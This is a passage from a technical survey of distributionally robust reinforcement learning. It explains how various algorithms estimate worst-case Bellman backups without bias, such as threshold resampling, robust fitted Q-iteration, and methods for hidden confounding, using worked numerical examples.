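In round n, their algorithm draws one next state for every pair from a simulator. It updates the two running means with steps proportional to n^(−τ), for some τ between 1/2 and 1, and then updates Q with steps proportional to 1/n. They prove a central limit theorem in which the error of Q, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with an explicit covariance matrix. The running means converge more slowly, but the small steps of Q average out their errors. The theorem requires a unique best action in every state and γ(1 + √(2ρ)) < 1, which for γ = 0.9 means ρ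 below about 0.006.

They tested it on an inventory problem with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, where γ(1 + √(2ρ)) is 1.013, slightly outside the condition. The error shrank like n^(−0.49), and the theoretical 95 percent region contained 92.8 percent of 1,000 runs. Both results concern error relative to the approximate problem. The approximate Q-function can differ from the true robust one by up to γρ/(1 − γ) times its span, and more data do not reduce that gap.

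### Threshold resampling for total variation

Jiao and Li avoid dual optimization by turning each observed next state into a draw from the worst-case distribution. For a fixed V, the agent applies the recipe for the total-variation worst case to individual transitions:

- If the value of the observed next state is below a threshold, keep the state.
- If it is above the threshold, replace the state with one where V is lowest.
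- If it equals the threshold, replace the state with a probability chosen so that the overall replacement probability is ρ.

In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 10 and state 10 has probability 0.5, so when the agent samples state 10, it replaces that state with state 0 in 40 percent of cases. The average value of the resulting next state is 5.4, the correct worst-case mean, so an ordinary Q-learning update that uses this state is unbiased.

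The agent doesn't know the threshold or the replacement probability, so it has to estimate them from the trajectory. Jiao and Li use bisection. The agent counts how often next-state values exceed the midpoint of an interval, then keeps the half in which this frequency crosses ρ. They stop at a narrow interval instead of a single threshold because the frequency can jump. In the example, the agent would replace state 10 every time with a threshold of 9.99 and never with a threshold of 10.01. Within the final interval, the agent replaces states at random so that the overall replacement frequency is close to ρ.

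The threshold depends on V, which changes during learning, so the algorithm works in stages. In each stage, it updates Q using an older value function, whose thresholds it estimated in the previous stage, and estimates thresholds for the latest value function. It never uses the same transitions to choose a threshold and to evaluate the result, which prevents the overfitting that makes the plug-in estimate too high. Errors in the thresholds still cause some bias, but this bias shrinks as the stages grow longer.

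The algorithm stores two thresholds and one probability for each pair, so its memory grows with S × A. Storing a full transition model takes S² × A numbers. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, these are about ten thousand and ten million. The number of transitions needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

1/(μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, ρ}) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ)),

where t_mix is the time the trajectory takes to forget its starting point.

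For small ε, this bound is lower than the corresponding one for ordinary Q-learning whenever ρ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, it is lower by a factor of 20. Robust values are easier to estimate because they span a narrower range. The adversary can move probability ρ to the worst state from any state-action pair, so optimal robust values in different states differ by at most about 1/ρ, or 5, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100.

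The guarantee assumes that the trajectory keeps visiting every state-action pair and that its distribution quickly stops depending on where it began. The batch sizes and step sizes also depend on μ_min, which an agent would rarely know in advance. The replacement rule works only for total variation, because the KL and chi-square worst cases reweight all next states.

### Learning exponentiated values

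For a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient λ, the bias comes entirely from the logarithm in −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)]. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) introduces robust fitted-Z iteration, which avoids the bias by learning the average inside the logarithm. The paper also shows that the penalized problem is equivalent to one with a risk-averse agent.

Define Z(s, a) = E_p[exp(−V(s′)/λ)]. The robust Q-function is then r(s, a) − γλ log Z(s, a). Each round starts from the current fit Z_k and has three steps:

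1. For every transition in the offline dataset, compute V(s′) as the maximum over actions b of r(s′, b) − γλ log Z_k(s′, b).
2. Form the target exp(−V(s′)/λ).
3. Fit Z_{k+1} to these targets by least squares, as a function of s and a.

The target's conditional mean is exactly the new Z, so one next state per pair is enough, as in ordinary fitted Q-iteration. In the running example with λ = 7.88, the targets are 0.281, 0.467 and 1 for states 10, 6 and 0. Their conditional mean is 0.427, and −7.88 × log 0.427 gives the correct penalized value, 6.70. The regression averages over neighbouring transitions before the logarithm is applied. A noisy fit still leaves some upward bias, but this shrinks as the fit improves. Step 1 requires the reward of every action at each next state, so the agent must know the reward function or fit it separately.

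The method is most sensitive to errors in Z where values are high. An error of e in Z changes the penalized value by about λe/Z, and Z can be as small as exp(−V_max/λ). Suppose the next state always has value 100 and λ = 10, so that Z is about 0.000045. If the estimate of Z is too high by 0.001, the penalized value drops from 100 to about 69. If the next state always had value 0, the same overestimate would change the penalized value by only 0.01. A larger λ reduces the problem but also makes the agent less robust.

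A fixed radius would require a different penalty weight for each state-action pair in each round. The agent could fit a separate Z for every weight on a grid, but choosing the best weight from noisy fits would again favour positive errors.

Changing the uncertainty set can also make the backup linear in p. A contamination set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ρ to p and weight ρ to an arbitrary distribution. Its worst case is (1 − ρ)E_p[V] + ρ min V, which Xu and colleagues estimate without bias from one sample, using the target (1 − ρ)V(s′) + ρ min V. This target is also the one-sample plug-in estimate for total variation. Its average, 5.92 in the example with ρ = 0.2, is therefore too optimistic for a total-variation ball but exact for a contamination set. The contamination set is less demanding because its adversary takes probability from all next states in proportion, rather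 than from the best ones.

### From finite tables to continuous states

| Method | Uncertainty model | Data | Error that more rounds do not remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel, unlimited level | KL ball | Simulator, about 5 next states per backup | None |
| Multilevel, capped level | Total-variation or Wasserstein ball | Simulator, cost grows with the cap | Bias of the largest batch |
| Weighted batch sizes | KL or chi-square ball | Simulator, fixed batch | Remaining bias of the combination |
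| Variance-reduced batches | KL ball | Simulator, large batches | Bias set by the batch size |
| Tracking two moments | KL ball, small radius | Simulator, 1 next state per pair and round | Approximation error |
| Threshold resampling | Total-variation ball | One trajectory | None if the stages keep growing |
| Exponentiated values | KL penalty | Offline dataset | Regression error |

Of the methods in the table, only exponentiated-value iteration was designed for function approximation and offline data, and Zhang, Hu and Li analyse its sample complexity in that setting. The proofs for the other methods assume a finite set of state-action pairs. Their bounds typically contain the number of pairs, the frequency of the rarest pair or the smallest transition probability. In a continuous space, the first is generally infinite, the second zero and the third undefined.

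The three multilevel and weighted estimators and plain batches can still run with a simulator, because they need only several next states from whichever pair the agent chooses. They cannot use a dataset with one next state per pair.

Moment tracking could work with such a dataset, because the means of V and V² given a state-action pair are ordinary regression targets. A separate network could fit each mean, but the central limit theorem would no longer apply, and the variance would be the difference of two fitted quantities, which can be negative. Threshold resampling and dual-variable tracking store numbers for each pair, and in a continuous space these would have to be learned functions of state and action. Resampling also needs the lowest value in the whole space, which is easy to look up in a table but requires a search or a known fail-state when states are continuous.

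## How does robust fitted Q-iteration work when each state-action pair is seen once?

Robust fitted Q-iteration, an offline algorithm by Panaganti and colleagues, fits a single dual function g(s, a) instead of tuning a separate dual variable for every state-action pair. Separate tuning is not possible in a continuous space because the data almost never include the same pair twice. Each round runs two regressions on the same transitions, one to fit g and one to fit Q.

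### One minimization instead of many

For a total-variation ball with a lowest value of 0, the worst mean at one pair is minus the minimum over η of E_p[(η − V)₊] − (1 − ρ)η. An exact robust backup would solve this problem at every pair. Panaganti and colleagues instead let η be a function of the pair and average the expression over the data distribution μ:

L(g) = E_μ[ E_p[(g(s, a) − V(s′))₊] − (1 − ρ)g(s, a) ].

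Their exchange result shows that the smallest value of L over all integrable functions g equals the average of the separate minima. A function that minimizes L also gives an optimal dual variable at every pair, except possibly on a set of pairs with probability zero under μ.

For any g, the expression at each pair is at least its minimum there, so L(g) is at least the average of the minima. If we set g at every pair to an η that minimizes the expression there, L(g) equals that average. We can do this because the choice at one pair does not restrict the choice at any other.

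In a continuous space, infinitely many separate choices need not form a function that one can average. A theorem from Rockafellar and Wets's textbook *Variational Analysis* rules this problem out under two conditions:

- The expression at each pair is continuous in η and, for each fixed η, measurable in the pair. Measurability is a mild regularity condition that makes averages well defined.
- The set of allowed functions is decomposable. This means that one can take any allowed function, replace its values on some region with those of any bounded measurable function, and still have an allowed function.

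The set of all integrable functions is decomposable, and the theorem does not require g to be smooth. But the function classes an algorithm can fit, such as fixed-size neural networks, are generally not decomposable, because changing the function in one region also changes it elsewhere. The best g in such a class may therefore have a higher loss than the average of the separate minima.

For example, suppose the data contain two pairs equally often. The first is the running example, with next-state values 10, 6 and 0, and the second has the same probabilities but half the values. With ρ = 0.2, the best dual variables are 10 and 5, and the worst means are 5.4 and 2.7. If g must take the same value at both pairs, the best choice is 10. The first result is still 5.4, but the second drops to 1.7, so the average is 0.5 too low. Panaganti and colleagues assume that restricting g to their class of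 dual functions lowers the average by at most a small amount, whichever Q-function the algorithm has reached.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with Q₀ = 0. Round k has four steps:

1. For every transition in the dataset, compute the next-state value v_i = max_b Q_k(s′_i, b).
2. Fit the dual function g_k by minimizing the sample average of (g(s_i, a_i) − v_i)₊ − (1 − ρ)g(s_i, a_i).
3. Compute the regression targets y_i = r_i + γ(−(g_k(s_i, a_i) − v_i)₊ + (1 − ρ)g_k(s_i, a_i)).
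4. Fit Q_{k+1} by least squares to the targets y_i, as a function of s and a.

After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In step 3, γ multiplies the negative of the loss from step 2. Minimizing the loss in step 2 therefore chooses the g that maximizes the average target, as in the dual. The negated loss also equals min(v_i, g) − ρg, the clipping form of the total-variation backup with g as the clipping level.

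In the first round, every v_i is 0, so the best g is 0 and Q₁ is a fit to the rewards. The adversary has no effect until the second round. The best clipping levels change with V in every round, so the algorithm has to fit g again each time.

In this example of a later round, ten transitions use the same action and start from ten different but neighbouring states. Every reward is 1, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2. The next-state values are 10 five times, 6 four times and 0 once. Both g and Q are regression trees, and all ten state-action pairs fall in one leaf of each tree, so both functions are constant over these pairs. The average dual loss is −4.2 at g = 6, −5.4 at g = 10 and −5.0 at g = 12. Its minimum is at g = 10, which gives the targets in the fourth column.

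| Number of transitions | Next-state value v | Ordinary target | Robust target with g = 10 | Target with g = v at every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.00 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.40 | 4.60 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average | 7.4 | 7.66 | 5.86 | 6.33 |

Least squares sets Q_{k+1} in this leaf to the average of the targets, 5.86, which equals the exact robust backup, 1 + 0.9 × 5.4. One target is negative, which no robust value can be, but this does no harm because the regression uses only the average.

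In the practical version, neural networks replace the trees, and gradient steps on batches of 1,000 transitions replace the exact fits. Panaganti and colleagues start from existing offline algorithms in which a generative model proposes actions similar to those in the dataset, so the maximum in step 1 ranges only over such actions. Two Q-networks estimate each value, and the algorithm weights the lower estimate by 0.75 and the higher one by 0.25 to counteract the upward bias from maximizing over noisy estimates. Only the dual step and the target differ from the non-robust version. The networks for g and Q train together over 500,000 updates, so g is fitted while the value function is still changing.

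### How neighbouring pairs share information

The dual step fits a function g by quantile regression. If g cannot change quickly between neighbouring state-action pairs, its fitted value at each pair is close to the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the next-state values pooled from that pair and its neighbours, so samples from the neighbours replace repeated visits to one pair.

Robust fitted Q-iteration requires neighbouring state-action pairs to have similar upper quantiles of outcomes, in addition to the similar averages that ordinary fitted Q-iteration requires. When a robot moves from dry floor onto ice, the average outcome of an action may barely change while the spread increases sharply. A smooth g would then be wrong on both sides of the boundary.

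With regression trees, the amount of pooling is the number of transitions in each leaf. If a leaf contains m transitions whose next-state values have the same distribution, its average target is the plug-in backup from m next states. The upward bias calculated earlier for plug-in estimates therefore applies, with m as the number of samples. Larger leaves reduce this bias but are more likely to mix state-action pairs that need different dual variables.

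### When g fits every transition

The failure at a leaf with a single transition is one case of a more general failure. The derivation below uses only the loss and target from the paper by Panaganti and colleagues, but it does not appear there.

Suppose g is flexible enough to take a separate value at every pair in the dataset, and no pair occurs twice. The sample average in step 2 then splits into one problem per transition. The loss for transition i falls with slope −(1 − ρ) while g is below v_i and rises with slope ρ above it, so the minimum is at g(s_i, a_i) = v_i. The positive part in the target vanishes, which leaves

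y_i = r_i + γ(1 − ρ)v_i.

This is the plug-in target for a single next state, so the method reduces to ordinary fitted Q-iteration with discount factor γ(1 − ρ), and the worst mean in the running example is 5.92 instead of 5.4. The last column of the table shows the same effect on the ten transitions, where the average target is 6.33 instead of 5.86.

This happens because the exchange result holds for any data distribution, including the empirical one, in which every pair has exactly one next state. Minimizing the sample loss over all functions therefore solves the inner minimization correctly at every pair, but for a ball around the single observed next state instead of one around p. Restricting the class of dual functions is thus more than a computational convenience, because without a restriction the algorithm has no information about how widely the next states from a pair are spread.

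Panaganti and colleagues used networks with such a restriction in their experiments. The dual network has two hidden layers of 64 units each, while each Q-network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. For the simulated hopping robot, the dual network has about 5,000 weights, far too few to reproduce the next-state values of a million transitions. A much larger dual network, a smaller dataset or long training without regularization would increase the risk of memorization.

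### When g is too rigid

A dual function that cannot vary enough causes an error in the opposite direction. If g does not depend on the sampled next states, the average target at a pair is

r + γ(E_p[min(V, g)] − ρg).

The robust backup is the highest value of this expression over all choices of g, so any other choice gives a result that is too low. This happened with the two pairs that shared a dual variable of 10, where the estimate was 1.7 instead of 2.7. The estimate is too high only if g has adapted to the particular next states in its own targets.

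In their proof, Panaganti and colleagues use the fact that the error has the same sign at every state-action pair. Its average over the data distribution is therefore exactly γ times the amount by which L(g) exceeds its minimum, so the dual loss on fresh transitions directly measures how much error a poor g causes.

It also gives a test for overfitting. Suppose g copies the next-state value of the nearest pair in the training data. At a new pair in the running example, g is then 10, 6 or 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, independently of the new next state. The resulting estimates are 5.4, 4.2 and 0, which average 4.38 under these probabilities. On the training transitions, the same g gives 5.92. A dual loss that is much lower on the training data than on held-out data is therefore a sign that the targets are too optimistic.

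One remedy is to fit the dual function g on half of the transitions and compute the targets on the other half, then swap the halves. For a fixed Q_k, g then causes only downward errors on average. Jiao and Li's threshold resampling relies on a similar separation. The drawback is that each g is fitted to half as much data.

An agent can underestimate values and still fail to avoid risk. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state with value 4, while a risky one leads to value 8 or 0 with equal probability. With ρ = 0.2, the correct dual variables are 4 and 8, and the worst means are 3.2 and 2.4, so the agent prefers the safe action. If g fits every transition, both estimates are 3.2. If g is 10 for both actions, because better outcomes elsewhere in the data dominate the fit, both estimates are 2. In either case, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action. To penalize risk correctly,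 g has to track how the upper end of the outcome distribution varies across state-action pairs without fitting individual outcomes.

### Penalized φ-divergences

In their 2024 paper, Panaganti and colleagues extend the method to a whole class of φ-divergences, with a fixed penalty coefficient λ instead of a radius. Their algorithm, robust φ-regularized fitted Q-iteration, keeps the two regressions. The loss for one transition becomes

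λφ\*((g(s, a) − v)/λ) − g(s, a),

where φ\* is the convex conjugate from the general dual. The target is again the reward minus γ times this loss. The exchange result carries over, and one dual function is enough because λ is the same constant at every pair.

The harm from overfitting depends on the divergence. For a single transition, the best g is v + λ for KL and v for chi-square. In both cases the loss is −v and the target is r + γv. A dual function that fits every transition therefore removes all robustness, because a KL or chi-square adversary cannot move probability away from the only observed next state.

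With a total-variation penalty and a lowest value of 0, overfitting is harmless because any g between 0 and λ that minimizes the loss for one transition gives the target r + γ min(v, λ). This is the clipped form derived earlier, which needs no dual variable, so an implementation can skip the dual step. The KL penalty does not need a dual function either, since the exponentiated-value method of Zhang, Hu and Li learns the required average directly. The general method is therefore most useful for the third penalty, chi-square.

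### Adding online data from the nominal model

An offline dataset may contain few of the pairs that the learned policy goes on to visit. The same 2024 paper addresses this with HyTQ, which stands for hybrid robust total-variation-regularized Q-iteration. It combines an offline dataset with new experience from the nominal model, for tasks that end after H steps. It fits separate functions g_h and Q_h for each step h, and each round works as follows:

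1. Take the greedy policy for the current Q-functions.
2. For each step h, collect one new transition by running this policy in the nominal model, and add it to the data for that step.
3. Go backwards from the last step to the first. At each step, fit g_h by the dual loss, then fit Q_h to the resulting targets.

The offline data now have to represent only the experience of the best robust policy in the nominal model, whereas the purely offline algorithm needs data that cover what any policy might visit. If the value estimates are too high in some region, the learned policy goes there and collects data that correct them. These data depend on earlier results, so the transitions are no longer independent, and Panaganti and colleagues prove a new error bound for fitting g to such data.

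HyTQ uses the total-variation penalty, so its dual step is unnecessary too. It can run as ordinary hybrid Q-learning with next-state values clipped at the penalty coefficient λ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds the horizon H, so if λ is H or more, clipping changes nothing and the method has no robustness.

Panaganti and colleagues could not extend the method to other divergences. For those, their analysis would require online samples from the worst-case model, which the agent cannot interact with. The approach that works for total variation gives error bounds that grow exponentially with H when applied to other divergences.

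### Learning online with a pair of dual functions

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, do without offline data altogether. They also return to a ball with a fixed radius, for KL, chi-square and total variation. The general dual for such a ball has two dual variables, a price λ for divergence and a shift η, and both differ from pair to pair. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit two dual functions, λ(s, a) and η(s, a), by minimizing the average over transitions of

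λρ − η + λφ\*((η − v)/λ).

They extend the exchange result to pairs of functions. In the running example with a KL ball and ρ = 0.1, the two functions should return about 7.9 and 14.6. (The sign of the shift changes between formulas in the paper, so an implementation should start from the dual itself.)

Overfitting the second function can also remove robustness. With KL or chi-square and one next state per pair, the loss for a transition falls toward its lower limit, −v, as the dual multiplier approaches 0, and the target approaches the ordinary one. A learned multiplier near 0 is also correct where the next state is certain or the radius is very large, so it doesn't prove overfitting.

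Since the agent has no data at the start, it also needs a strategy for exploring. The algorithm, called RFL-φ, keeps a set of candidate Q-functions and repeats four steps:

1. From the set, pick the candidate that promises the highest value in the initial state.
2. Run its greedy policy for one episode in the nominal environment and store the transitions.
3. For every remaining candidate, fit the two dual functions to the stored data and compute the robust targets.
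4. Discard the candidates whose squared error on these targets is much larger than the best achievable.

The agent performs well if the chosen candidate is right, and if the candidate is too optimistic, the episode tends to produce data that rule it out. Here the dual functions influence which data the agent collects, whereas in the offline algorithm they affect only the targets.

Ghosh and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total gap over all episodes between the best robust value and the robust values of the policies the agent used. If the function classes contain the exact backups and dual functions, regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the average gap per episode shrinks to zero. The bound also depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, but not on the number of states. This dimension measures how many times a candidate can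 fit all earlier data and still have a large error on new data.

The theorem bounds the number of samples but not the computing time, and step 3 requires a separate dual fit for every candidate, which is infeasible for large neural networks. The KL result also cannot hold as stated for small radii. Its number of samples is proportional to ρ², so learning would need almost no data when ρ is close to 0, even though the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

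### Hidden confounding and debiased targets

The same kind of regression also appears when the uncertainty comes from unrecorded information. Hospital records show which treatment a patient received, but doctors may have based the decision on signs that nobody recorded. If they gave a drug mostly to patients who looked very ill, the drug will seem worse in the data than it is. In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) compute the worst value consistent with a limited amount of such hidden information.

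The limit is a number Λ ≥ 1, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden information may raise or lower the odds of treatment. If doctors treat half of all patients with a given record and Λ = 4, an individual patient's probability of treatment can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. This also limits the transition model, in which the probability of each next state can be between 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times the observed probability.

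The worst case multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by the highest factor and all other probabilities by the lowest. For the factors to average 1, the worst outcomes must have a total probability of 1/(1 + Λ), here one fifth. In the running example, this fifth consists of state 0 and a probability of 0.1 from state 6. The worst mean is 2.5 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 6.8 = 5.75.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden information is drawn afresh at each step and depends only on the current recorded state, which keeps the problem a Markov decision process. A permanent hidden trait, such as an undiagnosed chronic disease, would violate this assumption. With more than two treatments, the adversary's choices for different treatments may contradict one another. The result is still a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than necessary.

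Let Y be the ordinary target for a transition, α the lowest factor and κ = 1/(1 + Λ) the fraction of worst outcomes. The algorithm first estimates how often doctors chose each treatment, which determines α. At every time step, it then fits the κ-quantile of Y by quantile regression, as a function z(s, a), and uses z to compute the targets for Q. The obvious target is

αY + ((1 − α)/κ) × (Y if Y ≤ z, otherwise 0).

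Its average is correct if z is the exact quantile, but an error in z changes it in direct proportion. Bruns-Smith and Zhou therefore add a correction that has mean zero at the exact quantile. With this correction, the expression in the second pair of brackets becomes

−(z − Y)₊ + κz.

This is the expression in the target of robust fitted Q-iteration, with z in place of g and κ in place of 1 − ρ. The earlier target therefore already contains the correction, which duality produces automatically. Bruns-Smith and Zhou nevertheless list the correction as a difference between the two methods.

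In a total-variation example, the correction removes most of the error caused by a misestimated quantile. If V is uniform between 0 and 10 and ρ = 0.2, the correct quantile is 8 and the worst mean is 3.2. With a fitted quantile of 9, averaging only the values below it and counting all others as 0 gives 4.05, whereas the dual target gives 3.15. With a fitted quantile of 7, the two results are 2.45 and 3.15. The error of the dual target grows with the square of the quantile error. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove more generally that if the quantile error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, its effect on Q shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

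They compared both targets in a simulation with 25 state variables, four time steps and 5,000 data points. They used linear models for z and Q although the true functions are nonlinear, so the model for z was deliberately too simple. At Λ = 2, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated value from 0.69 to 0.41. At Λ = 15, it reduced the error from 433 to 2.7 and the share of wrong actions from 8.2 percent to 0.004 percent. The correction helps most at high Λ because the uncorrected target then multiplies errors in the quantile by a large factor.

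The correction does not protect against overfitting. If z equals Y at every transition, the corrected target is αY + (1 − α)Y = Y, and the algorithm becomes ordinary fitted Q-iteration for any Λ. Bruns-Smith and Zhou avoid this in their proofs by fitting z and Q on separate parts of the data. In their experiments they used all the data for both, which is less risky with linear models than it would be with large neural networks.

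## What happens when the worst next states never appear in the data?

A dual function lets neighbouring state-action pairs share samples, but it cannot add next states that none of them produced. Two separate restrictions limit which outcomes an estimated worst case can include.

Two restrictions can keep the worst next states out of the estimated backup. The first comes from the definition of the uncertainty set. A KL or chi-square ball contains only distributions within the support of the nominal model p, so the adversary can't use a state that p never reaches. The second comes from sampling. The plug-in estimate centers the ball on the empirical distribution, so its adversary can only reweight the sampled next states and can't use those that p produces but the sample missed. More data relaxes the second restriction but not the first. A Wasserstein ball imposes neither, because it can include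 both states that p never reaches and states that the sample missed.

### Outcomes that the sample misses

With one sampled next state per state-action pair, the KL plug-in estimate has no other next states to shift weight to, so in the running example it averages 7.4 instead of 5.91.

A larger sample helps only if it includes the bad outcome. A sample of ten next states misses state 0, which has probability 0.1, about 35 percent of the time. The sample then contains only the values 10 and 6, and no KL radius can bring the estimate below 6. If each value appears five times, the estimate at ρ = 0.1 is 7.12. The same can happen with ten neighbouring transitions in one leaf of a regression tree.

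Rarer outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose a next state of value 0 has probability 0.001 and all others have value 100. A KL adversary with ρ = 0.1 raises the probability of the bad state to about 3.75 percent, so the true worst-case mean is 96.25. A thousand samples miss the bad state with probability 0.37, which makes the estimate 100. If the state appears once, the estimate is correct, and if it appears twice, the estimate is about 95.4. The error therefore depends mainly on whether the state appears. The error also can't be detected from a sample that misses the state, because all the sampled values are equal and the standard error is zero.

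The table shows how much weight the adversary gives to a single bad state when all other states are equally good and ρ = 0.1.

| Nominal probability | KL worst-case weight | Chi-square worst-case weight | Samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 19.5% | 29 |
| 0.001 | 3.75% | 1.10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.19% | 0.03% | about 3 million |

As an event's nominal probability p shrinks, its worst-case weight falls in proportion to √p under chi-square, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/p) under KL. KL backups are therefore especially sensitive to events that a dataset is unlikely to contain.

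Under total variation, the worst-case mean is much less sensitive to missing a rare bad state if the agent already knows the lowest value in the space. The adversary moves probability only to a state with that value and leaves the weights of other bad states unchanged. If values range from 0 to 100, missing a state of probability 0.001 then changes the worst-case mean by at most about 0.1.

### The lowest value under total variation

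The difficult part of using the total-variation dual is finding V_min, the lowest value in the whole space, which Panaganti and colleagues call infeasible with function approximation. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the worst mean is 5.4 + 0.2 × V_min for any V_min of 0 or less. Several substitutes exist, but some overestimate V_min and others underestimate it, even when V itself is accurate.

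| Substitute for V_min | When it is exact | Error in the backup otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, from a fail-state | A fail-state exists and no value is negative | Too low if every state is worth more than 0, too high if some values are negative |
| Lowest value in the batch | The batch contains a worst state | Too high |
| Lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ | Some state yields the lowest reward forever | Too low |
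| Lowest value in the pair's own support | The adversary may not leave the support of p | Too high for an unrestricted ball |

The fail-state assumption suits a robot that can collapse, but adding an artificial fail-state to a problem without one changes the problem. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that the addition is harmless at ρ = 0, because the nominal model never reaches the fail-state. For a larger ρ, the adversary can move probability to it. In the earlier example with next-state values 10 and 6, adding a state of value 0 lowers the worst-case mean at ρ = 0.2 from 7.2 to 6.

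In *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang and Hong (2023) compare their own method with algorithms that use a version of the batch minimum. These algorithms store action values in a buffer during training and take the worst one. The buffer holds only values from visited states, which makes the backup too high. The backup can also become too low if a poor estimate from early in training stays in the buffer.

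A lower bound from the reward range can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is −100. If the true lowest value is −20, using the bound in its place at ρ = 0.1 lowers a single backup by about 8. The error compounds over repeated backups. If the bound is too low by e, the final values drop by γρe/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), which is about 73 for e = 80.

In a task that never ends, this large error need not affect the policy. As long as the substitute is lower than all next-state values, it enters every target as the same constant, so all Q-values shift equally and the ranking of actions stays the same. If episodes can end, the value of a finished episode remains 0 while the value of continuing falls, so the agent may learn to end episodes early.

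The last substitute restricts the ball to the support of p. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work on total variation made this restriction implicitly by defining the distance through likelihood ratios. They prove that the dual with the minimum over the whole space is valid without it. If a designer wants the restriction, each pair has its own lowest value, which must again be estimated from samples. With one sampled next state, the lowest observed value is V(s′), so the plug-in estimate averages 7.4 again.

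### Not knowing how to act in the worst state

Missing data can also leave the agent not knowing what to do in a bad state. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent restricted to interacting with the nominal environment may then fail to learn a good robust policy, however long it trains.

Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves under the nominal model. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and ρ = 0.2. The total-variation adversary moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.2. The best policy has a robust value of 2.58, compared with 2.50 for a policy that always picks the wrong action in the bad state.

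The agent never sees the bad state in the nominal environment, so it can only guess which of the two possible environments it is in. In at least one of them, it loses an average of 0.04 or more per episode, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. By chaining such examples, Lu and colleagues obtain a loss proportional to ρ times the episode length H times the number of episodes.

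Making the bad state barely reachable does not help much. If the nominal model reaches it with probability 2^(−H), or about one in a trillion for H = 40, the agent needs a number of episodes exponential in H to learn about it. The difficulty then also applies to KL balls, because the adversary can greatly raise the probability of such a state.

The difficulty goes away if a simulator can start in the bad state or an offline dataset contains enough transitions from it. Logs of normal operation often contain few or no such transitions, because operators try to avoid bad states.

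#### The vanishing-minimal-value condition

Lu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible under total variation if rewards are never negative and the lowest optimal robust value in the state space is 0. The agent then has nothing to gain in a worst state, so it does not need to know how to act there. In the example above, the bad state is worth 0.7 with two steps left if the agent chooses correctly, so an agent that does not know the right action may earn less.

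A fail-state is sufficient for this condition but not necessary. Suppose one state has reward 0, another has reward 1, and the nominal model moves from the first to the second with probability exactly ρ. The adversary can reduce that probability to 0, so in a two-step task the zero-reward state has a robust value of 0, even though the nominal model can leave it.

Under the condition, the worst mean over a total-variation ball equals 1 − ρ times the worst mean over the set of distributions that give each next state at most 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal probability. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the worst distribution in this set puts weights 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125 on states 10, 6 and 0. Its mean is 6.75, and multiplying by 0.8 gives the same 5.4 as before.

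The new set stays within the support of p, so the agent can learn what it needs from the nominal environment. The set also limits how much the adversary can raise the probability of a rare event, here to 1.25 times its nominal value. The factor 1 − ρ accounts for the probability that goes to a worst state whose value is known.

For S states and A actions, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues needs a number of episodes proportional to min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² to reach accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors. For H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is a tenth of the bound for ρ = 0. The result covers finite state spaces. In an inventory application, Lu and colleagues meet the condition by treating an excessive backlog as an absorbing emergency state.

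Ghosh and colleagues assume that every distribution in the ball stays within the nominal support in their online algorithm with function approximation. KL and chi-square balls satisfy this by definition, but total variation balls need an additional assumption.

### Reweighting a small batch of simulator draws

Some researchers design the uncertainty set around the samples they can obtain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, define a "double-sampling" set. The simulator draws m next states from p, and an adversary picks one of them at random. The adversary may set the probabilities based on the draws, but they must stay within a ball of radius ρ around the uniform distribution, which gives each draw probability 1/m.

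For m = 2, the target is

r + γ[(V(s′₁) + V(s′₂))/2 − ρ|V(s′₁) − V(s′₂)|].

ρ is the amount of probability the adversary shifts from the better draw to the worse one, so it is at most 1/2. The target is an unbiased estimate of the robust backup for this set because the set's definition includes the random batch.

In the running example, two independent draws from p differ by 3.08 on average. With ρ = 1/6, the value Zhou and colleagues use in their experiments, the worst mean is 7.4 − 3.08/6, or about 6.89. In the worst distribution, the probabilities of states 10, 6 and 0 are about 0.83, 1.13 and 1.3 times their nominal values. Its KL divergence from p is only about 0.015.

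The batch size also limits the adversary. With two draws, the lowest worst-case mean it can reach is the expected value of the lower draw, which is 5.86 here. More generally, the adversary can choose only states that appear in the batch, so a batch of m draws can raise a state's probability by at most a factor of m. With two draws, an event of probability 0.001 gets a weight of at most 0.002. A KL adversary at ρ = 0.1 would give it a weight of 0.0375, and matching that takes at least 39 draws.

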